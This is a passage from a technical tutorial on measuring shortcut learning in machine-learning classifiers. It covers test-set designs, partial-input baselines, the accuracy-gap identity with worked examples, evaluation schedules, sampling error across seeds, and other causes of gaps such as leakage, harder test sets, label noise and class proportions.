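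|---|---|---|
| Shortcut removed | About 50% | A hard task or a damaged image also gives 50%. The set misses shortcuts that the model uses only when they are present. |
| Shortcut reversed | 0% if every example conflicts | Swapped labels, or another feature that was reversed along with the shortcut, give the same result. |
| Shortcut randomised | 50%, a mixture of 100% on consistent examples and 0% on conflicting ones | The overall figure looks like guessing. |
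| Shortcut shown alone | Close to 100% | A model may be able to use the shortcut but not rely on it when the core feature is present. |
| New source | The correlation strength in the new data | Every other difference between the sources also affects accuracy. |

The weakness of the randomised set is easy to fix if its makers record the shortcut's value for each example. They can then calculate accuracy separately for consistent and conflicting examples, and a model that guesses gets about 50% on both. This often makes a randomised set the best choice, because it contains a reversed set and a consistent set of equal size.

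### Near-zero accuracy and chance accuracy

A model can score 50% on a balanced binary test set for many reasons. It may be untrained, the images may be too blurred, or the core feature may be too difficult. A model that scores 5% is wrong 95% of the time, so it must be using something that carries information about the label but points to the wrong one. Random guessing would almost never score this low: even with only 20 examples, it would get one or none right about once in 50,000 attempts.

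The maths-grading results of Matton and colleagues show the difference. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models' average AUC was 0.961 with the opinions as in training, 0.563 with the opinions randomised and 0.062 with them reversed. On the reversed set, the models graded 5.9% of the solutions correctly, and a model that used only the opinion would have got 5%.

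The accuracy of 56.3% on the randomised set would have been hard to interpret alone, because grading the solutions was difficult for these models anyway. Models trained in the same way on data where the opinions were uninformative still got only 57.1% of the reversed set right. Accuracy near 50% could therefore have come from a model that checked the mathematics badly, but 5.9% is too far below 50% to be explained that way.

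An intermediate score can also reveal partial reliance on the shortcut. On the reversed biographies, the models scored 29.2%, compared with about 5% expected from gender alone and 85.5% for models trained on balanced data. They had evidently learned something about the two occupations but often relied on gender instead.

With more than two classes, recording which wrong answer the model gives helps identify the shortcut. In one experiment in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, classifiers learned to recognise ten digits from images whose texture always matched the digit. They scored 98.7% on matching images and 0.5% on conflicting ones, where guessing would give 10%. They chose the digit associated with the texture on 97.5% of the conflicting images, which is much more direct evidence of the shortcut than the low accuracy.

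The distinction matters even more for robots, which can fail at a task in many ways. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests systems that control a robot from images and a written instruction, in scenes where an irrelevant visual cue is associated with a different task from the instructed one. It separately counts the attempts in which the robot starts on the task associated with the cue. A robot that picks up the right object and drops it has failed, but has not used the shortcut.

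### Shortcuts that appear only when present

Real networks often learn the third rule in the CIFAR-10 example, "line if there is one, otherwise object". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) trained text classifiers on film reviews and online comments, plus some artificial examples in which inserted words determined the label. In their test set, the inserted words always gave the correct label and the rest of the text was irrelevant to it. The classifiers scored at least 99.7%. Classifiers trained without the artificial examples scored 50%, which confirmed that nothing else in the set predicted the label.

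On the original test sets, which had no inserted words, accuracy dropped by at most 0.6 points on average. Testing only without the shortcut would therefore have barely revealed the problem. When the words were inserted, the classifiers followed them almost every time, even in the roughly half of the artificial examples where the text pointed to the other label.

Boland and colleagues found a milder version in chest X-rays. In one experiment, a small square at a random position appeared only in training images of one class. The trained network had an AUC of 0.554 on a test set where squares were equally common in both classes, and 0.704 on a test set without squares. A network trained without squares had an AUC of about 0.75 on both sets, so learning the shortcut lowered the AUC by about 0.20 when the squares were randomised but only about 0.05 when they were removed.

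Removing the shortcut can also make the images easier to classify. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with textures, when the texture carried no information about the label, classifiers scored 57.9% on images with the texture and 65.9% on images without it. The gap was negative because the texture had been obscuring the objects. Adding a shortcut can make images harder to classify. Noise lowered the AUC of Boland and colleagues' clean skin-lesion network from 0.811 to 0.749, even though that network had no chance to learn the noise as a shortcut. The simplest way to detect such differences in difficulty is to train a control model without the shortcut.

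Testing on the shortcut alone overstates how much a model relies on it, the opposite bias to removing the shortcut, because a model will use the shortcut when no other cue is available. When texture matched the label in 75% of the CIFAR-10 training images, classifiers followed the texture in 48.0% of cases where the object was barely visible, but in only 29.3% of cases where a clear object contradicted it. This design is therefore good for establishing that a model has learned a shortcut, but poor for measuring how much the shortcut affects ordinary predictions.

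### Looking for an unsuspected shortcut

All the designs except new data require someone to name the shortcut first. If nobody has a candidate, a partial-input baseline can help find one. This is a model that receives only part of the input, chosen so that it should not be enough to solve the task. If the model does well, that part contains a shortcut.

The standard example is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, which gives 33.3% accuracy, but *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) cites 57.7% for such a model. The paper's own results table has a lower figure, 45.8%, which is still well above chance. The hypothesis-only model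 can beat guessing partly because words like "nobody" and "never" occur mostly in contradictions.

For questions about images, the equivalent is to withhold the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the 20% expected from guessing when they answered medical questions without the images, even though the questions had been selected because they required them. This does not show how the models arrived at their answers. A model may have learned regularities in the questions, or may know from earlier training which diagnoses are common.

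Brown, Yang and colleagues separated these two sources in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). They used five-fold cross-validation to train and test a text-only model on a benchmark's own questions, then subtracted the model's score before training. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, training added 17.9 points, so the question text contained strong regularities. For example, the answer to over half of the counting questions was "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, training added almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. It probably relied mostly on prior knowledge.

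A positive result does not mean the shortcut explains most of a model's accuracy. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models given only text scored 9 to 23 points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 45 to 55 points above it when given the full input. On some benchmarks, the test finds almost no shortcut. When *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) withheld the images and videos from GPT-6 Astra, the model's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, and it answered only 4 of 522 tasks correctly on all three attempts.

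A dataset can still contain shortcuts when partial-input models fail on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input model could detect, because the patterns depended on combining the parts, as in XOR. They also found such patterns in SNLI. By adding simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model, they solved 15% of the examples that earlier work had classed as "hard" because the hypothesis alone was not enough.

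Another approach is to limit the model instead of the input. Dagaev and colleagues argue that if a very simple network does almost as well on a difficult task as a large one, there is probably a shortcut. They gave each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, its own artistic style. A network with a single convolutional layer of four channels scored 70.1% on the styled images, compared with 8.5% when they trained and tested it on the original photographs. A ten-layer network trained on the styled images scored 88.0% on them but only 0.5% on the original photographs, which is chance.

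A simple model's high accuracy alone is weaker evidence of a shortcut when the task is easy. On handwritten digits with class-specific colours, the simple model scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%, but the simple model also scored 90.8% on ordinary digits.

Developers can also break down validation accuracy by any recorded attribute, such as hospital, scanner or year, and look for combinations of attribute and label with unusually low accuracy. The validation set often already contains evidence of a shortcut, since one with a correlation strength of 90% still conflicts with the label in 10% of examples. Boland and colleagues added a square at a fixed position in X-rays, with a 75% correlation to the label. The network's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it identified) differed by 39 percentage points between images that agreed with the training pattern and images that did not,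 compared with 2 points for the network trained without squares. This method can only find shortcuts that correspond to attributes someone has recorded or can label afterwards.

Data from a new site need no such labels. If the shortcut is specific to one hospital's equipment, accuracy should fall at other hospitals, but so much else changes between sites that the fall is hard to attribute to the shortcut. Boland and colleagues' skin-lesion network, trained without any artificial shortcut, dropped from an AUC of 0.811 to 0.677 on a second collection of skin images. Natural shortcuts in the original images may have contributed, as may differences in cameras, patients and labelling. A drop at a new site is best treated as a reason to look for a shortcut, which a matched test set can then confirm.

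### Shifted sets that keep the shortcut

New data can also fail by preserving the shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that several benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions do not reverse any correlation from training. One of them tests models on satellite images taken several years after the training images. A shortcut that still works on the later images will raise both validation and test accuracy, so no gap will open between them.

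In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found this problem in widely used variants of ImageNet. They looked for shortcuts among spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. For each of the 1,000 classes, they searched for a set of about 5% of the frequencies that was enough for a trained network to recognise the class. These frequencies mostly corresponded to textures. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of complete pictures of window screens, but 94% of pictures reduced to the selected frequencies.

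They then compared classes with such a shortcut to classes without one. The shortcut classes did better on ordinary ImageNet images and on two shifted sets that largely preserve texture: the rebuilt ImageNet test set described earlier, and a set with added noise, blur and weather effects. The shortcut classes did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, where the texture is missing or very different. On hand-drawn sketches, the two groups did about equally well.

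Shortcut classes could have higher accuracy on ordinary images because they are easier to recognise, but that would not explain why they had lower accuracy than other classes on renditions. The comparison is still less direct than an experiment in which researchers add or remove the shortcut themselves.

Some shifted test sets can favour the model that relies more on shortcuts. A transformer called CCT and a ResNet-50 both scored about 80% on ordinary ImageNet images. CCT had more shortcut classes, yet it scored 57.7% on the images with noise, blur and weather effects, against 48.9% for the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT benefited from the textures while also learning other features.

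They also tested the networks on versions of each set that contained only the selected frequencies, which showed them which sets preserved the shortcut. The same check works for other shortcuts. If a model trained on the shortcut alone does better than chance on the proposed shifted set, the set has not fully broken the shortcut.

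## Measuring the gap between the curves

A 20-point gap can come from a model that follows the shortcut almost every time or from one that follows it only occasionally, depending on how many examples in each set conflict with the shortcut. A short calculation separates the effect of how often the model follows the shortcut from the effect of how many examples conflict with it.

### The gap identity

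Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on shortcut-consistent examples and $b$ its accuracy on shortcut-conflicting ones. Let $p$ be the correlation strength of the validation set and $q$ that of the shifted test set. Every example belongs to one of the two groups, so the accuracy on each set is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$:

$$A_{\text{val}} = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad A_{\text{shift}} = qa + (1-q)b.$$

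Subtracting gives

$$G = (p-q)(a-b).$$

The factor $p-q$ depends only on the data, and $a-b$ describes the model. If $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.85$, the gap is a tenth of $a-b$, so even a model that uses only the shortcut has a gap of just 10 percentage points. If $p = q$, there is no gap, whatever the model has learned. Dividing each gap by its own $p-q$ makes gaps from different pairs of validation and test sets comparable.

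In the stars and moons example, $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $q = 0.5$, so the predicted accuracy is 50%. The fully connected network that Geirhos and colleagues trained scored 51.0%.

For a binary task, $a-b$ is also the correlation between the predictions and the shortcut on a balanced set, if the classes are coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The correlation with the label is $a+b-1$, so the gap alone doesn't measure how closely the predictions follow the label. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked both correlations while training small networks on artificial data.

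The identity assumes that the examples within each group are equally hard in both sets. If the accuracies on the shifted set are $a'$ and $b'$ instead, the gap becomes

$$G = (p-q)(a-b) + q(a-a') + (1-q)(b-b'),$$

and the last two terms have nothing to do with the difference in correlation strength. They can appear even when the individual images are equally clear. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, has 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Both kinds are shortcut-conflicting. If the model finds one kind harder, a shifted set with equal numbers of each will give a different $b$ from a validation set with the training proportions.

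### A worked example

Suppose $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.5$. The table shows two checkpoints from one run, and a third that could have followed the early one if training had gone wrong.

| Checkpoint | $a$ | $b$ | Validation accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.98 | 0.10 | 93.6% | 54.0% | 39.6 |
| Later | 0.98 | 0.94 | 97.8% | 96.0% | 1.8 |
| False recovery | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |

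Between the early and later checkpoints, accuracy on conflicting examples rises by 84 points, but validation accuracy rises by only 4.2, so most of the change doesn't show up in validation accuracy.

In the false recovery, the model has stopped following the shortcut because it has lost most of what it learned, for instance because the learning rate was too high. It has a smaller gap than the later checkpoint but is a much worse model. A partial failure is easier to overlook. If $a$ falls from 0.98 to 0.80 while $b$ stays at 0.10, the gap shrinks from 39.6 to 31.5 points, even though the model has learned nothing about the conflicting examples.

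The remedy is to plot $a$ and $b$ as separate curves, as Chou and Hoang do. In a real recovery, $b$ rises while $a$ stays high. If nobody has recorded which examples conflict with the shortcut but the correlation strengths are known, the two overall accuracies are enough to solve for both:

$$a = \frac{(1-q)A_{\text{val}} - (1-p)A_{\text{shift}}}{p-q}, \qquad b = \frac{pA_{\text{shift}} - qA_{\text{val}}}{p-q}.$$

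This is a poor substitute for recording the groups, because dividing by $p-q$ magnifies the noise. With 2,000 examples per set, the standard error of $b$ at the early checkpoint is about 2.4 points when estimated this way, compared with 0.9 points when $b$ is calculated directly from the 1,000 conflicting examples in the shifted set.

The example uses the correlation strengths of Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the birds of each class match their background in the training set, but only 50% do in the official validation and test sets. The official validation set is thus a shifted test set in the sense used here. Comparing accuracy on it with accuracy on the official test set would show almost no gap, however much the model relied on the background.

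Holding out a fifth of the training set would give a proper validation set, but it would contain only about 37 landbirds on water and 11 waterbirds on land. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes how to avoid this shortage by measuring each group's accuracy on the official test set, then averaging the results using the training proportions. The identity then uses $p$ from the training set, but $a$ and $b$ from the shifted set. Differences in difficulty cancel out because both accuracies come from the same images, but the calculation also can't detect any other difference between the training data and the test set.

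### When to evaluate

A model may learn a shortcut within the first epoch, so evaluating once per epoch can be too infrequent. Monin measured validation and test accuracy after every training step. In some runs, a lasting gap opened before step 500, less than halfway through the first epoch. With one evaluation per epoch, the gap would already have been present at the first measurement, and Monin could not have known whether the curves had ever moved together.

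Chou and Hoang logged accuracy every 100 epochs. In their one-layer models with the strongest shortcut, accuracy on consistent examples was already nearly perfect at the first logged epoch. That interval was short enough to show whether a model eventually learned the true rule, but too long to measure how quickly it learned the shortcut.

Sometimes the shortcut dominates only early in training. Lim and colleagues trained networks on digits with a colour or a patch as the shortcut, and the predictions matched the shortcut better than the true label only in this early phase. The shortcut still lowered final accuracy, which was about 92% on the coloured digits, compared with over 98% for a network trained on ordinary digits.

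A reasonable schedule is to evaluate after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the interval reaches about half an epoch, and then to keep the interval fixed, because models can also change abruptly late in training. In Monin's setting, this gives 11 evaluations in the first epoch. Scoring an example takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so scoring 4,000 examples takes about 2% as much as training for an epoch of 60,000.

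Both accuracies need to come from the same checkpoint. Suppose a model uses no shortcut and its accuracy on both sets rises steadily from 50% to 90% during one epoch. Scoring the shifted set half an epoch before the validation set would produce a 20-point gap, even though the two accuracies were equal at every checkpoint. Subtracting the best shifted accuracy in a run from the best validation accuracy can cause the same problem, since the two maxima may come from different checkpoints. So can comparing an accuracy averaged over an epoch, which many training programs print by default, with one measured at the end.

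### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for sampling error. If the two sets contain different examples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{val}}(1-A_{\text{val}})}{n_{\text{val}}} + \frac{A_{\text{shift}}(1-A_{\text{shift}})}{n_{\text{shift}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{val}}$ and $n_{\text{shift}}$ are the numbers of examples. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For accuracies of 90% and 86%, the results are:

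| Examples per set | Standard error in points | 95% interval for the 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | −2.4 to 10.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 3.4 to 4.6 |

With 200 examples per set, sampling alone could produce a 4-point gap. With 2,000, sampling alone is very unlikely to explain it, though the size of the gap is still uncertain by a factor of three.

Using the same underlying examples in both sets, as in the maths-grading experiment, reduces the standard error. An example that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, so part of the noise cancels out. Miller derives the correction for two models that answer the same questions, which also applies to one model that answers two versions of each question. If the correlation between the paired scores is 0.5, the standard error with 2,000 examples falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

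Related examples within a set make its measured accuracy less certain. Pasting 200 birds onto ten backgrounds each produces 2,000 images, but they carry less information than images of 2,000 different birds. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage tripled when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

The formula is also unreliable for small groups and extreme accuracies, which are common when a model relies on a shortcut. If a model misclassifies all 11 held-out waterbirds on land, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the accuracy were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data and found that, with 100 examples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, another formula for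 proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 0 correct out of 11, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 26%.

A large test set can still contain a very small group. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from two scanners. During training, they tracked the probability that the network gave to the correct answer for each test image. This probability was notably low for three diseased patients, all imaged on the same scanner, and they concluded that the network was using the scanner as a shortcut. The test set had 10,931 images from that scanner, but only these three showed the disease. Three images alone would be weak evidence, but the probabilities for the thousands of healthy patients also separated by scanner, which is stronger support.

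### Checkpoints and seeds

A 3-point gap at 50 neighbouring checkpoints does not amount to 50 independent confirmations, because the weights change little between checkpoints and all are tested on the same examples. If the shifted set happens to contain unusually hard images, the whole curve is too low. Monin analysed windows of 100 training steps. Consecutive windows share 99 of their measurements, so he treated the whole run as the independent unit.

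Repeating a run with another seed produces new weights but usually reuses the same test examples. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) tests ten seeds on the same 2,000 held-out examples and reports separate counts for each seed wherever it pools a rate. One group of settings produced no shortcut errors in 34,800 evaluations. The paper gives no confidence bound for that zero because the usual calculation would have treated the evaluations as independent trials.

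Seeds matter because runs with nearly identical validation accuracy can differ far more on shifted data, as in the ImageNet and Dominoes experiments. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the data and the initial weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on ordinary examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. It ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share their words gives the wrong answer.

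Part of the variation between seeds is noise from the finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found a way to subtract this noise and applied it to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The true standard deviation between seeds was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set but 0.257 points on a set of sketches. Accuracy on the sketches therefore contributes most of the seed-to-seed variation in the gap. Shorter runs also varied more. On CIFAR-10, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points for runs of 4 epochs and 0.033 points for runs of 64.

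More test examples can't compensate for too few seeds. If the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds, the average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 3.2 points from seed variation alone. The test set adds its own error, which more seeds don't remove, but with 2,000 examples per set this error is only about 1 point.

Ten seeds also give only a rough estimate of how often something happens. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) calculates that a success rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way. He trained a very small transformer on modular arithmetic, and in some single runs, changing the number of processor threads appeared to determine whether the model grokked. Across 300 seeds, the change reversed the outcome in 49, but in both directions, and the overall rate did not detectably change. The thread count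 affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding, so the same seed can give a different result on another machine.

### What averaging hides

Averaging the curves over seeds can produce a curve that resembles none of them. In one of Ootani's settings, all ten runs stayed near chance and then improved sharply, at points ranging from about epoch 320 to 760. Their average would climb gradually over more than 400 epochs, as if each run had learned slowly and steadily. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts a decades-old warning by the psychologist Estes that infinitely many different sets of individual learning curves can have the same average.

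The average gap across seeds can also be one that no individual run has. Suppose half the seeds end at the later checkpoint of the worked example and half remain at the early one. Every run then has a gap of either 1.8 or 39.6 points, but the average is 20.7. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in transformers trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes, the seeds split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. Average accuracy rose smoothly with model size because more seeds succeeded, while an individual seed's results could jump from one size to the next. They compared model sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints.

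It is better to draw one thin line per seed and report how many runs recovered and when. If a summary curve is necessary, aligning the runs in time at their sudden changes before averaging will preserve the shape of those changes.

### Persistence rules

A rule that reports a gap whenever it exceeds a threshold will give a false alarm if someone checks often enough. If the gap had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident at each check, and the checks were independent, 200 checks would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time.

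A persistence rule filters out such brief fluctuations. It dates the gap from the first checkpoint above the threshold, but only if most checkpoints in the stretch that follows are also above it. Monin used a rule of this kind. Requiring most checkpoints instead of all prevents a single dip from cancelling a real gap. The stretch has to be longer than a typical fluctuation, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to be high or low together. Its length is best defined in training steps, because the interval between evaluations may change during the run.

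The rule delays detection, since nobody can confirm a gap until the stretch ends. It also does not protect against errors that persist. If the shifted set happens to be 2 points too hard, the gap will be 2 points too large at every checkpoint. The threshold therefore has to exceed the sampling error, for example at least two standard errors, which is about 2 points with 2,000 examples per set at the accuracies above.

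Re-synchronisation needs a persistence rule too. In one of Chou and Hoang's runs, accuracy on conflicting examples rose to 99.95% and then collapsed to 3%. The rule should require the gap to stay small and $a$ to stay high, which excludes the false recovery in the worked example. If the threshold for closing is somewhat lower than the one for opening, a gap that hovers near the boundary won't count as a series of separations and recoveries. Choosing both thresholds before looking at the curves prevents anyone from adjusting them to produce the expected pattern.

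## Ruling out other causes of a gap

Even a gap that is large, persistent and present in every seed can have a cause other than a shortcut. Anything that makes the validation examples too easy for the model, or the shifted examples too hard, will separate the two accuracy curves. Some of these causes produce a gap that opens and later closes, which is easy to mistake for a model that has stopped relying on a shortcut.

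### Leakage between training and validation data

Leakage occurs when information about the validation examples gets into training. *BRIDGE* (2026) distinguishes group leakage, where records from the same person or group fall on both sides of the split, from temporal leakage, where information from the future enters an earlier stage. Randomly splitting video frames causes group leakage because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A model that has memorised one frame can recognise the next, which raises its validation accuracy but doesn't help on footage from elsewhere.

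Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured the effect on networks that locate objects in images. They replaced the random split with one that grouped similar images and kept each group on one side. They then also gave more weight during training to groups on which the network did badly. The scores below are mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a network finds and outlines objects.

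| Images | Split | Training | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (BCCD) | Random | Ordinary | 92.4 | 85.6 | 6.8 |
| Blood cells (BCCD) | Grouped | Ordinary | 87.2 | 87.5 | −0.3 |
| Blood cells (BCCD) | Grouped | Reweighted | 88.8 | 89.2 | −0.4 |
| Drone footage (VisDrone) | Random | Ordinary | 38.0 | 29.1 | 8.9 |
| Drone footage (VisDrone) | Grouped | Ordinary | 30.6 | 29.2 | 1.4 |
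| Wheat fields (GWHD) | Random | Ordinary | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| Wheat fields (GWHD) | Grouped | Ordinary | 70.0 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

For the blood-cell images, Patil and colleagues compare the random split with the grouped split plus reweighting, which changes two things at once. The row between them shows that the grouped split closed the gap on its own. Reweighting then raised both scores by less than two points. Even the comparison without reweighting isn't a clean test of leakage, because a new split also changes which images the network trains on, and the test score rose by 1.9 points.

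The drone footage is better evidence. The test score hardly changed, but the validation score fell by 7.4 points, so most of the original gap came from an inflated validation score. For the wheat fields, a gap of 7.5 points remained. The test images came from Asian sites and the others from elsewhere, so this gap may reflect a real difference between regions. The paper gives these scores without error bars, so differences of about a point are not reliable.

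Developers can distinguish leakage from a shortcut by using a test set from the training distribution made up entirely of new patients, flights or fields. The shortcut still works on such a set, but memorising similar training images doesn't help, so any drop from validation accuracy points to leakage. Searching for near-duplicates takes less work. Patil and colleagues converted each image to a vector with a pretrained network and flagged validation images whose cosine similarity to some training image exceeded 0.95. Their grouped split reduced this overlap by 98.5% on the drone footage.

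Grouping images by visual similarity before splitting them can make the validation set's distribution differ from the training set's. If all photographs with a certain background end up on the same side of the split, a shortcut based on that background may no longer work on the validation set. Grouping by a known unit, such as the patient or the recording, carries less of this risk.

### Repeated selection on the validation set

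Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models to measure how much selection inflates the winner's score (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026). For each architecture, they repeatedly trained 30 configurations, picked one winner by test score and another by score on a separate validation set, and compared the two winners' test accuracies. Choosing on the test set gained only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, but up to 2.8 points on a text task with fewer than 3,000 examples in total. In 35 of 40 combinations of architecture and task, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

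The inflation grows slowly as more candidates are tried. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found an average inflation across 58 datasets of 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80. A standard theoretical bound allowed for 1.30 points with 80. The bound is so loose because all the candidates are evaluated on the same examples, so their scores share much of the same random error, which gives none of them an advantage.

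Checkpoint selection therefore can't explain a 20-point gap. Its effect on the curve also looks different, because choosing the best checkpoint inflates only that checkpoint's score. For small gaps, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) controls for selection by choosing the checkpoint on half of the examples and comparing its gain on that half with its gain on the other.

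### A harder test set

The ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues shows how easily a test set can become harder by accident. They asked annotators whether each candidate photograph showed its supposed class, and called the share who said yes the image's selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original images' selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on the set that required a frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the set of images with the highest frequencies. The labels were correct in all three sets, so the choice of images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

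Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matched set was harder than its makers had intended. Each measured frequency was noisy because it came from only a few annotators. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a similar filter, but the new candidates had not, so a high frequency for a new candidate was more likely to be due to chance. With 40 annotators per image, the average frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the replication, although the original measurements had put the replication slightly ahead. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

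A more recent explanation is that the standard score accepts only one label, although many photographs show several objects. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of the replication's images and 16% of the original ones. Across 315 models, accuracy dropped by about 6 to 14 points with standard scoring, and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct.

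The difference between 48% and 16% is probably exaggerated, since the two figures come from separate relabelling projects that may have applied different standards. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 34.4% and 30.0%, based on 1,000 images from each set. Their correction also cannot simply be added to that of Engstrom and colleagues, because annotators may be less likely to agree on a photograph that shows several things. Still, both analyses suggest that much of the accuracy drop came from how the test set was built and scored.

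A difference in difficulty can also produce a gap that opens and closes. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which a classifier of skill $s$ gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every validation image has difficulty 0 and every shifted image has difficulty 0.5. As skill rises during training, the accuracies are:

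| Skill | Validation accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |

The curves separate and come back together even though the model contains no shortcut. Recht and colleagues offer this model only as an illustration, and it ignores the accuracy a classifier gets by guessing. Their CIFAR-10 results show the gap narrowing as accuracy rises, though across finished classifiers instead of checkpoints. A classifier with 85.6% accuracy on the original test set lost 12.5 points on the new one, while a classifier with 98.4% lost only 2.9.

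The examples a model gets wrong distinguish difficulty from a shortcut. Harder images lower accuracy on both shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting examples, and rarely push a binary classifier's accuracy far below 50%.

### Label errors in one set

Wrong labels in the validation set can put test accuracy above validation accuracy. In *VISTA*, Corn and Weinshall (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, after corrupting some of the labels. The validation set had the same share of wrong labels as the training set, but the test set was clean. Test accuracy was above validation accuracy, and the two rose and fell together.

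The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the labels in a set have been replaced at random by one of the other $K-1$ classes, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the replacements. A model with true accuracy $A$ will then have a measured accuracy of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-r)A + \frac{r(1-A)}{K-1}.$$

With 40% of the labels corrupted in this way, Corn and Weinshall's ordinary network scored 59.4% on the clean test set. The formula predicts about 36% on the noisy validation set, a gap of −24 points. Such a comparison would not reveal a shortcut that lowered the model's accuracy on a shifted test set by 20 points.

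Label errors in the shifted set alone have the opposite effect. For a binary task, they add $r(2A-1)$ to the gap, which is zero while the model is guessing and approaches $r$ as its true accuracy approaches 100%. The gap therefore grows as the model learns and never closes, much like the gap for a model that keeps using a shortcut. With 5% of the labels wrong ($r = 0.05$) and a true accuracy of 95% ($A = 0.95$), the errors add 4.5 points. To check for this, people can relabel a random sample from each set without knowing which set each example came from.

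Label noise and shortcuts can interact, so finding label noise does not rule out a shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments on satellite images in which the training data contained both wrong labels and a correlation that changed in the test data. Models that did better on the training distribution did worse on the shifted one. This pattern disappeared when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models fitted the wrong labels. Developers should therefore correct the labels and measure the gap again before deciding that noise explains the whole gap.

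### Changed class proportions

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it changes when the class proportions change. *Spawrious* points out that the satellite benchmark with later test images also has different class proportions in African and non-African regions.

Suppose 90% of the patients in a validation set are healthy, compared with 50% in the shifted set. A model that correctly classifies 95% of healthy patients and 70% of sick ones will score 92.5% on the validation set and 82.5% on the shifted set. The gap is 10 points, even though the model's accuracy on each group is the same in both sets.

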